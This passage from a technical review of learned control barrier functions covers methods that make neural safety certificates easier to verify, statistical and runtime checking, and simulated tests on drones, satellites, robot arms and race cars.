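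These theorems all concern a network's output, but the second validity condition also involves its gradient. The network from the 2019 proof would be useless as a CBF. Its output is shaped like a staircase, flat over most of the region and very steep at the steps. In the car example, the true certificate rises by 1 metre per metre of distance, but the staircase rises by 40 metres per metre wherever it rises with distance alone. On those parts of its boundary, b does not depend on speed, so braking cannot stop it from falling. The first candidate for the car, b = d, failed for the same reason. Neither paper proves a similar theorem for gradients, so it remains an open theoretical question whether every useful certificate has a version that is easy to prove.

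### Fewer pieces on the boundary

Exact checkers spend most of their time on the linear pieces along the boundary b = 0, so SEEV's training procedure aims to reduce the number of these pieces. Zhang and colleagues penalise differences between the on-off patterns of boundary states rather than the number of pieces itself, which changes in jumps and so gives the optimiser no gradient.

They replace each neuron's on-off state by a smooth number between 0 and 1,

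s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−kz))

where z is the neuron's weighted sum and k, set to 4, controls how sharp the transition is. Training samples with |b| below a threshold stand in for the boundary. For each pair of these samples, the penalty adds up the squared differences in s over all neurons. If a neuron's sum is 0.5 at one state and −0.5 at another, the values of s are 0.88 and 0.12, which adds 0.58 to the penalty. If training moves the sums to 0.5 and 0.1, so that the neuron is on at both states, the contribution falls to 0.08.

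Applying the penalty to the whole boundary at once would favour the same pattern everywhere, which would make the boundary flat. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by sorting the samples into five clusters and comparing only pairs within the same cluster, so the boundary can still bend from one cluster to the next.

They trained networks for the simplified aircraft and the spacecraft with no penalty and with three different penalty weights. The last column gives the share of the safe region certified with the largest penalty weight, divided by the share certified with no penalty.

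| System | Neurons per layer | Pieces, no penalty | Weight 1 | Weight 10 | Weight 50 | Relative coverage, weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 8 | 26 | 25 | 23.3 | 13.3 | 1.006 |
| Aircraft | 16 | 116 | 119 | 111 | 98 | 1.055 |
| Aircraft | 8 | 40 | 38 | 36 | 13 | 0.937 |
| Aircraft | 16 (4 layers) | 156 | 170 | 147 | 64 | 1.038 |
| Spacecraft | 8 (2 layers) | 2,868 | 2,753 | 1,559 | 418 | 1 |
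| Spacecraft | 8 (4 layers) | 6,371 | 6,218 | 3,055 | 627 | 1 |
| Spacecraft | 16 (2 layers) | check timed out | 204,175 | 68,783 | 13,930 | not available |

The strongest penalty cuts the number of boundary pieces in the four-layer spacecraft network to about a tenth, at the same coverage. (The 6,218 given as the starting count in the paper's text is actually the figure for the weakest penalty.) The last row may be more important, because without the penalty the network in that row had too many pieces for the check to finish. With 13,930 pieces, the check would take a few minutes at the speed SEEV reached on its other spacecraft networks.

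The weakest penalty has little effect, and in two of the aircraft networks the number of pieces rose slightly. Only one network lost coverage under the strongest penalty. It went from 40 pieces to 13 and kept 93.7 per cent of its former coverage. The unchanged coverage on the spacecraft is weak evidence that simpler networks cover as much, because the region to avoid is so small. The spacecraft must stay out of a ball of radius 0.25 in a space 10 units wide, and the networks trained without the penalty already cover more than 98 per cent of the safe region. Leaving out a somewhat larger zone around the ball would barely change that figure.

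The penalty's effect also depends on k. Raising k from 4 to 8 reduced the average number of pieces for the spacecraft from 3,265 to 1,984, but only one of three training runs produced a valid certificate, whereas all three had at k = 4. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to gradients that become too large for stable training.

### A checker in the training loop

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much the checker's counterexamples help during training. They used Darboux and the eight-variable linear system, with four network sizes for each system and three random starts for each size. Each run trained for at most 50 passes through the data. Without counterexamples, 1 of the 24 runs produced a certificate that passed the check. When the program added each counterexample to the training data, 12 of the 24 runs succeeded.

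The gain is large, but half of the runs still did not succeed within the limit. One network size for the eight-variable system never produced a valid certificate, with or without counterexamples. These runs did not use the penalty on boundary pieces, so the improvement came from the counterexamples alone.

A branch-and-bound checker can replace the exact checker in the loop. Xinyu Wang and co-authors did this in their 2024 paper *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*. When such a check fails, some of the unproved regions may contain no real violation. New samples from those regions would all pass, so training on them would not make the network easier to prove.

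### Training on regions

Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, put the bounds into the loss itself. Their method applies to systems without a free input, ẋ = f(x), and starts from given sets of starting states and unsafe states. Translated into the sign convention used here, the loss adds three penalties:

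- the amount by which the upper bound of b over the unsafe set exceeds −ε
- the amount by which the lower bound of b over the starting set falls below 0
- for each region that may contain part of the boundary, the amount by which the lower bound on the rate of change of b falls below ε

When the training loss is computed from guaranteed bounds over entire regions, a loss of zero means that the bounds satisfy all the conditions throughout those regions, whereas an ordinary loss of zero means only that every sampled state passed. Reaching zero therefore proves the certificate, and no separate check is necessary.

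The network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0, but its interval bounds are loose. A penalty on sampled outputs gives the optimiser nothing to improve, because every output is already correct. A loss on the bounds rewards shrinking the two output weights to a tenth, which shrinks the bounds to a tenth and leaves the output unchanged. Training on bounds can therefore change a correct network so that the proof succeeds, as well as remove real violations.

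The boundary moves whenever the weights change, so the program has to locate it again at every step. It starts from the whole state space, computes bounds on b, and discards the regions where b cannot be zero. It then trims and splits the remaining regions and repeats the process a fixed number of times. Each region is a zonotope, a centrally symmetric shape with flat sides, such as a parallelogram. A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, so the bounds lose precision only at the activation functions and the products in the rate of change.

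Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested the method on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, with ten random starts for each. All 130 runs ended in a proof. They also ran Fossil 2.0, which trains and checks in a loop. The table lists average times for seven of the systems and gives Fossil's success rate where it was below 100 per cent. "Flat" means the certificate is a single affine function, with no activation function.

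| System | State variables | Certificate | Set-based training | Fossil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | two hidden layers of 5 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s |
| Darboux | 2 | one hidden layer of 8 | 5.2 s | 5.7 s (90%) |
| Lyapunov | 3 | one hidden layer of 8 | 2.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Linear | 4 | flat | 0.5 s | 9.9 s |
| Linear | 6 | flat | 3.1 s | 12.2 s (70%) |
| Linear | 8 | flat | 1.0 s | 47.7 s (80%) |
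| Ratschan | 9 | flat | 1.1 s | 1.6 s |

Fossil was faster on 4 of the 13 systems, although Kranzlmüller and colleagues write that it is consistently slower. On Exponential, for example, Fossil took 0.1 seconds and the other program took 19. The two programs ran on different laptops.

The main limitation, visible in the third column, is that every system with more than three state variables has a flat certificate, b = w·x + r, whose boundary is a single plane. Such a function has the same gradient everywhere, and a short formula gives its largest and smallest values over a box. A plane was enough to separate the starting states from the unsafe ones in these runs, so they provide little evidence of how the method would handle a network in eight or nine dimensions. The largest system with a nonlinear certificate has three state variables.

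Kranzlmüller and colleagues also varied the network while keeping the system and the search for the boundary fixed. Each entry gives the success rate over ten runs and the average time:

| Certificate | Linear system, 4 variables | Lyapunov, 3 variables | Exponential, 2 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100%, 0.6 s | 50%, 5.1 s | 0% |
| One hidden layer of 8 | 90%, 48.0 s | 100%, 1.2 s | 60%, 8.8 s |
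| Two hidden layers of 5 | 30%, 145.8 s | 80%, 19.1 s | 90%, 11.7 s |

This is some of the most direct evidence on whether expressive power makes proof harder. The larger networks can represent every flat certificate, at least to a close approximation. Yet on the linear system, adding one hidden layer made training 80 times slower, and adding two cut the success rate to 30 per cent. On the Exponential system, whose dynamics contain an exponential and a sine, the flat certificate never worked and the deepest network did best. Extra expressive power makes training slower or less likely to succeed when the system doesn't need it, and a designer usually cannot tell in advance how much it needs.

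The paper states that the method has polynomial complexity and so scales to many dimensions, but the proof covers a single training step and treats the number of boundary regions as given. For a curved boundary, the number of regions needed for tight bounds can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Splitting along only two of the variables avoided this growth in the experiments on the largest systems, and is enough when the certificate is flat.

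If the loss stops above zero, the certificate may be wrong, or it may be valid but the bounds too loose to prove it. The method assumes a system without a free input, so it yields a certificate for one fixed controller. Extending it to a control barrier function (CBF) would require bounds on the best permitted input in each region.

### Constraints built into the network

Some networks satisfy a constraint for every setting of their weights, so nobody has to prove it after training. HardNet, which Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, introduced, adds a final layer that corrects the network's output. For a single constraint a(x)·y ≤ c(x) on the output y, earlier work had already used the formula

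y = N(x) − (a(x)/‖a(x)‖²)·ReLU(a(x)·N(x) − c(x))

where N(x) is the uncorrected output. If N(x) meets the constraint, the ReLU term is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, the formula moves the output to the nearest point that meets it. In Min and Azizan's example, the network has two outputs, and the first must be at least x times the second. At x = 1, the layer changes an output of (3, 5) to (4, 4).

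This is the closed formula for the safety filter with one constraint and no limits on the input. For the car at 40 metres and 20 m/s, the CBF condition permits an acceleration of at most −4 m/s². If the network outputs −1 m/s², the layer changes it to −4 m/s². Unlike an ordinary filter, the layer is present during training. Gradients pass through it, so the network learns to drive well with the correction in place.

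HardNet extends the formula to several constraints with lower and upper limits, p(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ q(x), where each row of the matrix A contains the weights for one sum of the outputs. The layer raises each sum that is too low and lowers each one that is too high. Min and Azizan assume that the rows are linearly independent so that these corrections don't interfere with each other. A can therefore have at most as many rows as there are outputs.

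Min and Azizan also prove that HardNet keeps the universal approximation property, meaning that its networks can approximate every function in the relevant class that satisfies the constraints. With a single constraint, the permitted outputs form a half-space that contains the target function's value. HardNet moves any output outside the half-space to the nearest point in it, which never takes the output farther from any point inside. The correction therefore cannot make the approximation worse. Among the methods Min and Azizan compare, only HardNet both guarantees inequality constraints that vary with the input and has a proof of universal approximation.

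Both assumptions behind HardNet restrict its use with a CBF. For the car, the brake limit and the CBF condition together confine one number to a range, which fits the required form. A four-rotor drone, however, needs four rows for its rotor limits, and the CBF condition would add a fifth when there are only four outputs. The other assumption is that at every state, some output satisfies all the constraints, which for a CBF is the second validity condition. Outside the certified set, there may be no such output. For example, when the car is at 30 metres and 20 m/s, no final layer can produce an acceleration that meets both the brake limit and the CBF condition.

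BarrierNet, which Wei Xiao and co-authors published in 2023, applies the same idea to the full safety filter. Its last layer solves the filter's quadratic program, and training can pass gradients back through the solution. The earlier layers supply the proposed control input and adjust how strict the CBF condition is, much as the constant γ determines how early the car brakes. A network trained this way can make the car brake late on a clear road and early on a crowded one. However, someone still has to supply a valid b beforehand, as with an ordinary filter.

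Neither design therefore replaces a learned certificate, because both enforce a constraint that is already known. One can still apply HardNet's correction to the certificate itself. With a single output and the constraint that b(x) may not exceed h(x), the formula reduces to

b(x) = min(N(x), h(x))

Wherever this b is zero or positive, h is too, so the first validity condition holds for any weights. The second condition concerns the gradient of b, which depends on how the outputs at neighbouring states differ. Taking the minimum of N and h corrects the output at each state separately, so it does not control that difference. It also adds corners wherever N and h cross, which a checker has to cover too.

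## Statistical guarantees and checks during operation

Even a network trained for easy checking may have too many state variables for a proof over the whole state space. Designers then settle for a weaker claim. They either test the certificate at sampled states and use the results to draw conclusions about the rest, or check it while the machine is running, and only at the states the machine can reach next.

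### Filling the gaps in a grid

A grid of test points can amount to a full proof if the condition cannot change much between them. Let q(x) be the slack in the second validity condition under the best permitted input:

q(x) = max over u in U of ∇b(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(b(x))

Suppose q has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the grid points are the centres of d-dimensional cells with side s, every state is within s√d/2 of a grid point. So if q is at least Ls√d/2 at every grid point, it is at least zero everywhere.

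To find L with α(b) = γb, let M be the greatest speed of the state and G the greatest length of ∇b. Let K and H limit how fast the velocity f + gu and the gradient ∇b change per unit of distance. Then L = HM + GK + γG is large enough. For the car certificate d − v²/(2a), at speeds up to 20 m/s and with γ = 1, this gives an L of about 10. The table uses that value for a region that extends from −2 to 2 in every variable:

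| State variables | Points at spacing 0.05 | Slack needed at each point | Points needed if the slack is only 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,400 | 0.35 | 80,000 |
| 3 | 512,000 | 0.43 | 42 million |
| 6 | 2.6 × 10¹¹ | 0.61 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |

At a million points per second, checking the coarser six-variable grid takes three days and checking the finer one takes about 440 years. The exact car certificate cannot pass on any grid, because its slack is zero on the boundary.

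*Learning a Formally Verified Control Barrier Function in Stochastic Environment* (Tayal, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds the Lipschitz limits into training. Earlier work had done this for systems that move in discrete time steps, where a limit on the network itself is enough. In continuous time the condition contains the network's gradient, so the gradient needs a Lipschitz limit too. For example, the value of the rippled car certificate, with its extra term 0.01·sin(1000v), changes by at most about 13 per unit of distance, but its slope changes at a rate of up to 10,000. The gradient of a ReLU network has no such limit because it jumps at the network's corners, so the method needs smooth activations.

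Tayal and colleagues write that their method eliminates verification after training, but it shifts the computation to sampling. In the SEEV paper, Zhang and colleagues call the dense sampling that such methods need "computationally prohibitive". Bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant can also be loose. A common one is the product of the norms of the network's weight matrices. For y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), that product is 2, although y is always 0 and its true Lipschitz constant is 0.

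Their systems also have random noise, which adds a term with the second derivatives of b to the condition, so they limit those derivatives as well. But the condition does not make the certified set invariant in the strict sense they define. For example, a system with a single state variable x might follow dx = u dt + σ dW, where dW is the random push in each instant. If b = x, the second derivative of b is zero, so u = 0 satisfies the condition at x = 0. From there the noise carries the state below zero almost at once, and no bounded input can prevent it. With this kind of noise, a certificate can at best limit the probability that the state leaves the set.

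### Random samples

Random sampling avoids the growth with dimension. Suppose the conditions fail on a share ε of the states. A randomly drawn state then passes with probability 1 − ε, and N independent ones all pass with probability (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). This is at most δ if

N ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶, about 13,800 samples are enough, regardless of the number of state variables. If all of them pass, then with confidence 1 − δ fewer than one state in a thousand violates the conditions. Reducing δ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² only doubles the number of samples, but dividing ε by a thousand requires a thousand times as many. The samples also have to be new, because a network usually satisfies the conditions at states it was trained on.

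A region containing one state in a thousand can be large. In six dimensions, it can span 32 per cent of the range of every variable. The bound does not locate the violations, and a controller may steer the machine into them. A safety filter makes this more likely because it intervenes near the boundary of the certified set. If a layer around the boundary fills 0.01 per cent of the state space, an average of 1.4 of the 13,800 samples fall in it. Even if every state in the layer fails, all the samples pass about one time in four.

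Liu and colleagues sampled the boundary itself for their drone, which solves the problem of the thin layer. But sampling can still miss a single bad boundary state, and one can be enough to break invariance. The diamond 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| ≥ 0 has only two bad boundary points, so random samples of its boundary miss both with probability 1. Yet trajectories that start in 69 per cent of the diamond's area eventually leave it.

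Simulating whole trajectories from random starting states would expose the diamond within a few samples. This tests what happens to the machine rather than whether an inequality holds at one instant, so ε is the share of starting states from which something goes wrong. Most statistical work on learned safety functions uses simulated trajectories for this reason.

### DeepReach

Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced DeepReach in 2021 to solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation with a neural network instead of a grid. The network takes a state and a time and returns V(x, t), an estimate of the smallest safety margin h that the best control can guarantee between time t and a final time T. The equation for a finite horizon has an extra term for the passage of time:

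min{ h(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u in U of ∇V·(f(x) + g(x)u) } = 0

Training penalises the amount by which the network violates this equation at sampled states and times. It doesn't require correct values of V to be computed beforehand, apart from the final condition V(x, T) = h(x). The network uses sine activation functions. It also provides a controller, which applies the input that makes V rise fastest.

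The result is only as good as the training. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, treat it as a candidate and test it by simulation. They take all states where V at time 0 exceeds a chosen level, draw N of them at random, and simulate each under the learned controller until time T. An earlier method of theirs raised the level until no sample failed, so a few bad states could shrink the certified set drastically. The new method tolerates k failures and pays for them with a larger ε, which has to satisfy

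Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if the true failure rate is ε. With k = 0 it reduces to (1 − ε)^N.

The main example has three cars that drive at constant speed, steer within limits and must not collide, with nine state variables in all and δ set to 10⁻¹⁶. With no failures, the guarantee was that 99.999 per cent of the certified states are safe, and the certified volume was 0.56. Lowering the guarantee to 99.974 per cent increased the volume to 0.81. One set had 731 failures in 3,684,118 simulations.

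The two statistical methods named in the paper's title are interchangeable here. Scenario optimisation replaces a constraint that must hold for nearly all cases with one that must hold for the sampled cases. Conformal prediction ranks a new case among earlier ones to determine how likely it is to be worse than most of them. Lin and Bansal prove that the usual form of conformal prediction reduces to a scenario problem, and for a given N and k both give the formula above. Conformal results often come in a weaker form, though, which guarantees that a new state is safe with probability at least (N − k)/(N + 1) only on average over all the sample sets one might have drawn, whereas the formula with δ applies to nearly every individual set.

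When too many samples fail, Lin and Bansal retrain the network on the simulated outcomes, with a thousand times more weight on states it wrongly rates too high. At ε = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 10⁻¹⁶ the certified volumes were:

| Task | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 0.782 | 0.8 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

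In the last task, the original network had no usable certified set at this level, although its training had finished normally.

These are strong results for nine dimensions, where neither grids nor exact checkers are practical. They hold only up to the horizon T and for starting states distributed like the samples, and they depend on the simulator's accuracy. The method does not yet cover worst-case disturbances such as gusts. An ε of 10⁻⁴ is also not small for a machine in daily use, because a fleet that begins 10,000 manoeuvres a day from such states could average one failure a day.

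### Sampling around a racing drone

In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) do part of the sampling during operation. In their simulated race, one drone has to overtake another before reaching a gate, without entering the airflow beneath the other drone. The two drones have twelve state variables in total. A learned controller flies the overtaking drone, and the researchers use sampling to determine when to trust that controller.

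Before the race, the method simulates pairs of neighbouring starting states under the same control inputs and records how far apart the two trajectories drift. A state is certified if its trajectory reaches the goal safely with a margin large enough to cover that drift. This rule is cautious and excludes many good states, so during the race the program places a ball around the nearest point on the edge of the certified region and simulates 158 states drawn from it. If any fail, the program shrinks the ball to exclude the nearest failure and draws again, until a whole batch succeeds or it reaches a limit on the number of batches.

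The drone's guarantee, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, is far weaker than the one for the three cars. Smith and colleagues chose these values to keep the number of samples manageable at run time. They state that the bound applies to the sampled states and not to the states the drone visits.

The paper's formula for the balls is more cautious than necessary, and 158 successes in a fixed ball would support an ε of about 0.043. The paper does not resolve how repeated shrinking affects the confidence, but because each batch is new, the chance of accepting a bad ball is at most δ times the number of batches.

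The proof for the region computed before the race has a more serious gap. It limits the drift at each time step separately, with a 10 per cent chance of error at each, but guaranteeing a safe trajectory requires the limits to hold at all steps together. For a horizon of 30 steps, the paper's formula would require about 760 samples to guarantee this.

### Checking only what comes next

The exact checkers can also work during operation if they only have to cover a small region at a time. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, illustrate the potential savings by comparing two grids. For precision c, a grid over a d-dimensional region needs roughly (L/c)^d points, while a grid along a single trajectory needs only L/c. This somewhat overstates the savings, because nobody knows the trajectory in advance. A monitor therefore has to check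 every state the machine might reach, and this set has as many dimensions as the state space.

Their monitor is a program that runs beside the controller. It doesn't need to know how the controller works, only the dynamics and the limits on the input. For a ReLU certificate it repeats these steps at every control interval:

1. Read the current state and compute a "cone", a region that contains every state the machine can reach within the chosen horizon.
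2. If the cone does not touch the forbidden region, report no problem.
3. Otherwise, search along the line from the current state to a forbidden one for a point where b = 0, and identify the linear piece there.
4. Check the certificate's conditions on that piece, then spread to neighbouring pieces as SEEV does, but only to those that the cone reaches.
5. If a piece fails, trigger a fail-safe response.

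The guarantee also depends on timing. If the machine reports its state every τ seconds, each check must finish within τ seconds. The state it used may then be τ seconds old when the result arrives, and the next result may take another τ seconds. To give at least H seconds of warning at all times, each check must therefore look 2τ + H seconds ahead.

The horizon must be at least as long as the machine needs to avoid a hazard. When the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 30 metres from the obstacle, a one-second cone reaches only 23 metres ahead, even allowing for acceleration of 6 m/s². Step 2 would find no problem, although the car can no longer stop in time. Braking takes 3.3 seconds, so the cone must cover at least that long. A cone of that length touches the obstacle from as far as 100 metres away, and within that distance the monitor has to check the certificate at every interval.

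Step 2 also weakens the method's theorem, which states that a positive verdict guarantees that the certificate's conditions hold on the coming stretch of the trajectory. When the cone misses the forbidden region, the program does not check the certificate, so the verdict shows only that the machine cannot reach the forbidden region within the horizon.

### The satellite test

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite that approaches another and must stay within its line of sight. The model has six state variables and linearised dynamics, and the control interval is 0.1 seconds. For each of four networks, they ran 323 trajectories from random starting states and also used SEEV to attempt a full proof. The last two columns are for a horizon of 200 steps, or 20 seconds.

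| Hidden layers × neurons | SEEV's verdict and time | Trajectories with a warning | Average time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | valid, 50 s | 0 | 4.1 ms |
| 4 × 8 | valid, 253 s | 0 | 8.2 ms |
| 8 × 16 | none after 2 hours | 164 | 4.0 ms without a warning, 7.8 ms with one |
| 16 × 16 | invalid, 6 s | 181 | 4.4 ms without a warning, 8.9 ms with one |

The 8 × 16 network is the best argument for the method, because the monitor found violations in a certificate on which SEEV had reached no verdict. The horizon made a large difference. At 40 steps, only 5 trajectories of each of the two larger networks led to a warning. (The published counts for the 8 × 16 network leave 17 of the 323 trajectories unaccounted for at 200 steps.)

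The two larger networks have the same number of trajectories without a warning at every horizon: 318, 292, 255, 199 and 142. Such exact agreement would be unlikely if the outcome depended on the certificates. These are probably the trajectories whose cones never touched the forbidden region, and both certificates probably failed whenever the monitor checked them.

A check takes about 4 milliseconds, a small part of the control interval, and all the averages stay below 16 milliseconds. But the theorem requires every check to finish in time, which an average doesn't establish. Henzinger and colleagues expect checks to take longer near the boundary of the certified set, where the cone crosses many pieces, and a late answer does the most harm there.

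After about 20 minutes of operation, the monitor has also used as much computing time on the 2 × 8 network as SEEV needed for a one-time full proof. A full proof is therefore the better choice where it is feasible. The monitor is useful for networks too large to prove, or as an additional safeguard when the model may be wrong.

### When the check fails

A warning helps only if the machine can then do something safe. The usual arrangement, the Simplex architecture, pairs an unverified controller with a simpler, verified one that can take over. Henzinger and colleagues do not specify such a backup controller for the satellite. They mention a fail-safe or an override but concede that it may not react in time if the machine is already close to leaving the certified set.

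A fallback, like any backup manoeuvre, works only from the states in its own certified set. If the machine always stays inside that set, the fallback alone guarantees safety and the learned certificate adds nothing to the proof. The learned certificate is useful when it lets the machine leave the set, but the machine must then be able to return within the H seconds covered by the last successful check. A car can brake to a standstill, but a drone in a narrow gap may have nowhere to stop. The ability to return must therefore be proved separately, since neither a long horizon nor a fast monitor guarantees it.

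The racing drone has a fallback that lacks such a proof. When the drone is outside both the precomputed region and the sampled ball, a planner tries to steer it back by simulating many control sequences. Smith and colleagues say that no safety guarantee applies there and recovery is possible only if the drone can still reach a certified region. In their measurements, the program used this fallback in 38 per cent of control steps. The fallback took 158 milliseconds on average, and a full decision took 126, but the drone needs a new command every 100. They have not yet tested the method on real hardware, where these delays would matter.

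Even so, the combined system succeeded more often in 500 simulated races than the learned controller or the planner alone. This is evidence that the switching rule is useful in practice, regardless of the guarantee's value.

### Alarms without a model

Both of these programs make predictions with a model of the machine, so they cannot detect errors in that model. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses no model. Its certificates are for machines with random disturbances and use the opposite sign convention. The function B is never negative, is at least 1 outside the allowed region, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever leaving the allowed region is at most the starting value of B.

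The monitor bets against the certificate. It starts with a stake of 1 and at each step multiplies the stake by

1 + λ·(change in B)

where λ, the size of the bet, depends only on what has happened so far and never exceeds 1/B. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy has a positive expected gain. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, then says that the stake ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α. With α = 0.05 the alarm goes off at 20. If B rises steadily enough to multiply the stake by 1.2 at every step, that takes 17 steps.

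Cao and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot arm controlled by a large pre-trained network that acts on camera images and written instructions. They introduced six faults, such as rotating every movement command by 180 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. The arm left the permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without intervention, and in 19 when the monitor's alarm was set to lock the brakes. No alarms occurred in runs without a fault, and the monitor took 0.43 milliseconds per step. In most of the missed cases, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the stake had grown enough to trigger an alarm.

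The guarantee limits how often the monitor raises a false alarm by stopping a machine whose certificate is valid, but not how often it misses a danger. In the arm test, Cao and colleagues lowered the alarm threshold early in each run to catch more faults. With this change, 19 runs ended outside the workspace, compared with 40 under the standard threshold, but by their theorem it also raises the limit on false alarms from 10 to about 27 per cent. The satellite monitor, by contrast, should miss no danger if its model is right and its checks finish on time, but it may stop a machine that was in no danger.

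An alarm about the certificate can also occur when there is little danger. In one of the smaller test systems, 47 per cent of runs raised an alarm after a change in the dynamics, but none of a million runs left the allowed region.

### Repair

Stopping the arm did not help it complete its task. It completed 12 of the 180 faulty runs without the monitor and 10 with it. For the arm to complete more runs, the designer has to retrain the certificate, the controller or both on the recorded runs. This is the learner-checker loop with a monitor in place of the checker. Henzinger and colleagues suggest using the violations their monitor finds in the same way.

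Cao and colleagues used the recorded data to correct the arm controller's outputs. The arm then completed 101 of the 180 faulty runs and left the workspace in one. On another test system, they retrained the certificate and the controller together, and the share of unsafe runs fell from 42.88 to 0.04 per cent.

A repaired certificate has no guarantee at first, because retraining uses only violations the monitor found in states the machine has visited, and it can create new ones elsewhere. Cao and colleagues report that no run on the two smaller systems raised an alarm after retraining, but they tested from the same starting states as before. A bound like Lin and Bansal's would require testing the retrained system from a new set of random starting states.

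## Robots and vehicles: what has been proved and what only tested

Most results on realistic robots and vehicles are tests, usually in simulation. A test covers the whole system, including the parts that a proof makes assumptions about. A few hundred runs will expose a badly wrong certificate but can easily miss a rare failure. In several of these experiments, failures were not rare.

### Drones, a Segway and a satellite

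In 2021 Dawson and colleagues tested their robust certificates on seven simulated systems with four to nine state variables. The certificates cover reaching a goal as well as staying safe, so they combine a Lyapunov function with a barrier function. The researchers varied the models' parameters at random. For example, the larger drone's mass could be up to 50 per cent above its lowest value.

They compared the certificates with robust model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Five of the tasks have a safety rate:

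| Task | State variables | Learned certificate | Robust MPC, steps of 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone hovering near the ground | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| Drone with a learned model of ground effect | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Segway ducking under an obstacle | 4 | 100% | 21% |
| Satellite approaching another | 4 | 100% | 39% |
| Drone in a vertical plane, among obstacles | 6 | 83% | 53% |

The last row counts runs that reached the goal without a collision. Dawson and colleagues write that their controller satisfied the safety constraints in all cases. That is consistent with the 83 per cent success rate only if every failed run missed the goal without hitting anything.

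Model predictive control (MPC) was at a disadvantage because the version Dawson and colleagues used handles only linear models, and the Segway is far from linear. MPC also took 187 to 337 milliseconds to plan each 100-millisecond step, which is too slow to run in real time, while the filter based on the certificate took 4 to 19 milliseconds. On the two remaining tasks, in which a car follows an unknown path, the filter's tracking error was half of MPC's with a five-variable car model but more than six times MPC's with a seven-variable one. Dawson and colleagues also tried the sum-of-squares (SOS) method, but the search did not converge even with polynomials of degree 10.

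There are no proofs for the larger flying machines either, including Liu and colleagues' drone with a pendulum (ten state variables) and So and colleagues' F-16 model (16 state variables). In addition, So and colleagues flew two real drones. Dawson and colleagues' 2022 survey describes a simulated two-legged walker with 14 state variables that adapted when researchers changed the mass and inertia of its limbs. Its neural network learned the error in the model, and the certificate was obtained separately.

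### Cars at racing speed and in their lane

In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) simulated a small race car on a cluttered track 50 metres long and 4 metres wide. The model has six state variables, tyres that lose sideways grip, and a delay in the steering and the motor. The safety filter has no access to the model's equations. It uses three networks trained on data, one for the dynamics, one for the nominal controller and one for the barrier function.

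The barrier function is trained on simulations of 22 emergency manoeuvres from each sampled state, and each state is labelled with the clearance of the best manoeuvre. This is the backup-manoeuvre method with a choice of manoeuvres. At high speed, the labels differ most from a plain map of the obstacles. Below 1 m/s, none of the manoeuvres avoids the obstacle from 0.34 per cent of the states outside it, but above 4 m/s the share is 4.37 per cent.

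The next test used 200 new track layouts at each of two speeds. The planner chooses the car's path. The "formula filter" is a conventional barrier function for a simpler car model whose wheels never slip.

| Speed | Controller | Finished | Crashed or left the track | Stalled or ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s | Planner alone | 172 | 1 | 27 |
| 3.5 m/s | Planner with formula filter | 122 | 58 | 20 |
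| 3.5 m/s | Planner with learned filter | 166 | 0 | 34 |
| 4.0 m/s | Planner alone | 168 | 12 | 20 |
| 4.0 m/s | Planner with formula filter | 55 | 70 | 75 |
| 4.0 m/s | Planner with learned filter | 169 | 0 | 31 |

The formula filter is worse than no filter, because it enforces a certificate for a different car from the one on the track. The learned filter removed every crash, but at 4 m/s it did so mostly by causing more stalls, which rose from 20 to 31. Even with no failures in 200 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

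Vamsi and colleagues let their filter relax the barrier constraints when these conflict with the actuator limits, which it always enforces. The filter's optimization problem therefore has a solution at every state, even when a crash is unavoidable. They report that the problem was feasible at all 74,590 control steps, but this follows from the design and is not evidence of safety.

On a simpler benchmark, the filter always kept to the input limits, while SABLAS, an earlier method that treats those limits as a training penalty, reportedly did so in 53.38 per cent of episodes. SABLAS reached the goal more often, in 89 per cent of episodes against 71. A share of the 100 test episodes would be a whole-number percentage, so the 53.38 per cent figure probably counts something finer, such as time steps.

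Hardware tests on cars are smaller. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) reports that a one-tenth-scale car got through both of the obstacle layouts it was tested on. A motion-capture system in the room supplied the positions of the car and the obstacles 20 times a second. The learned function takes only the car's position and a map of the obstacles. Without the car's speed, it cannot represent stopping distance, so the planner's forward simulation has to account for braking.

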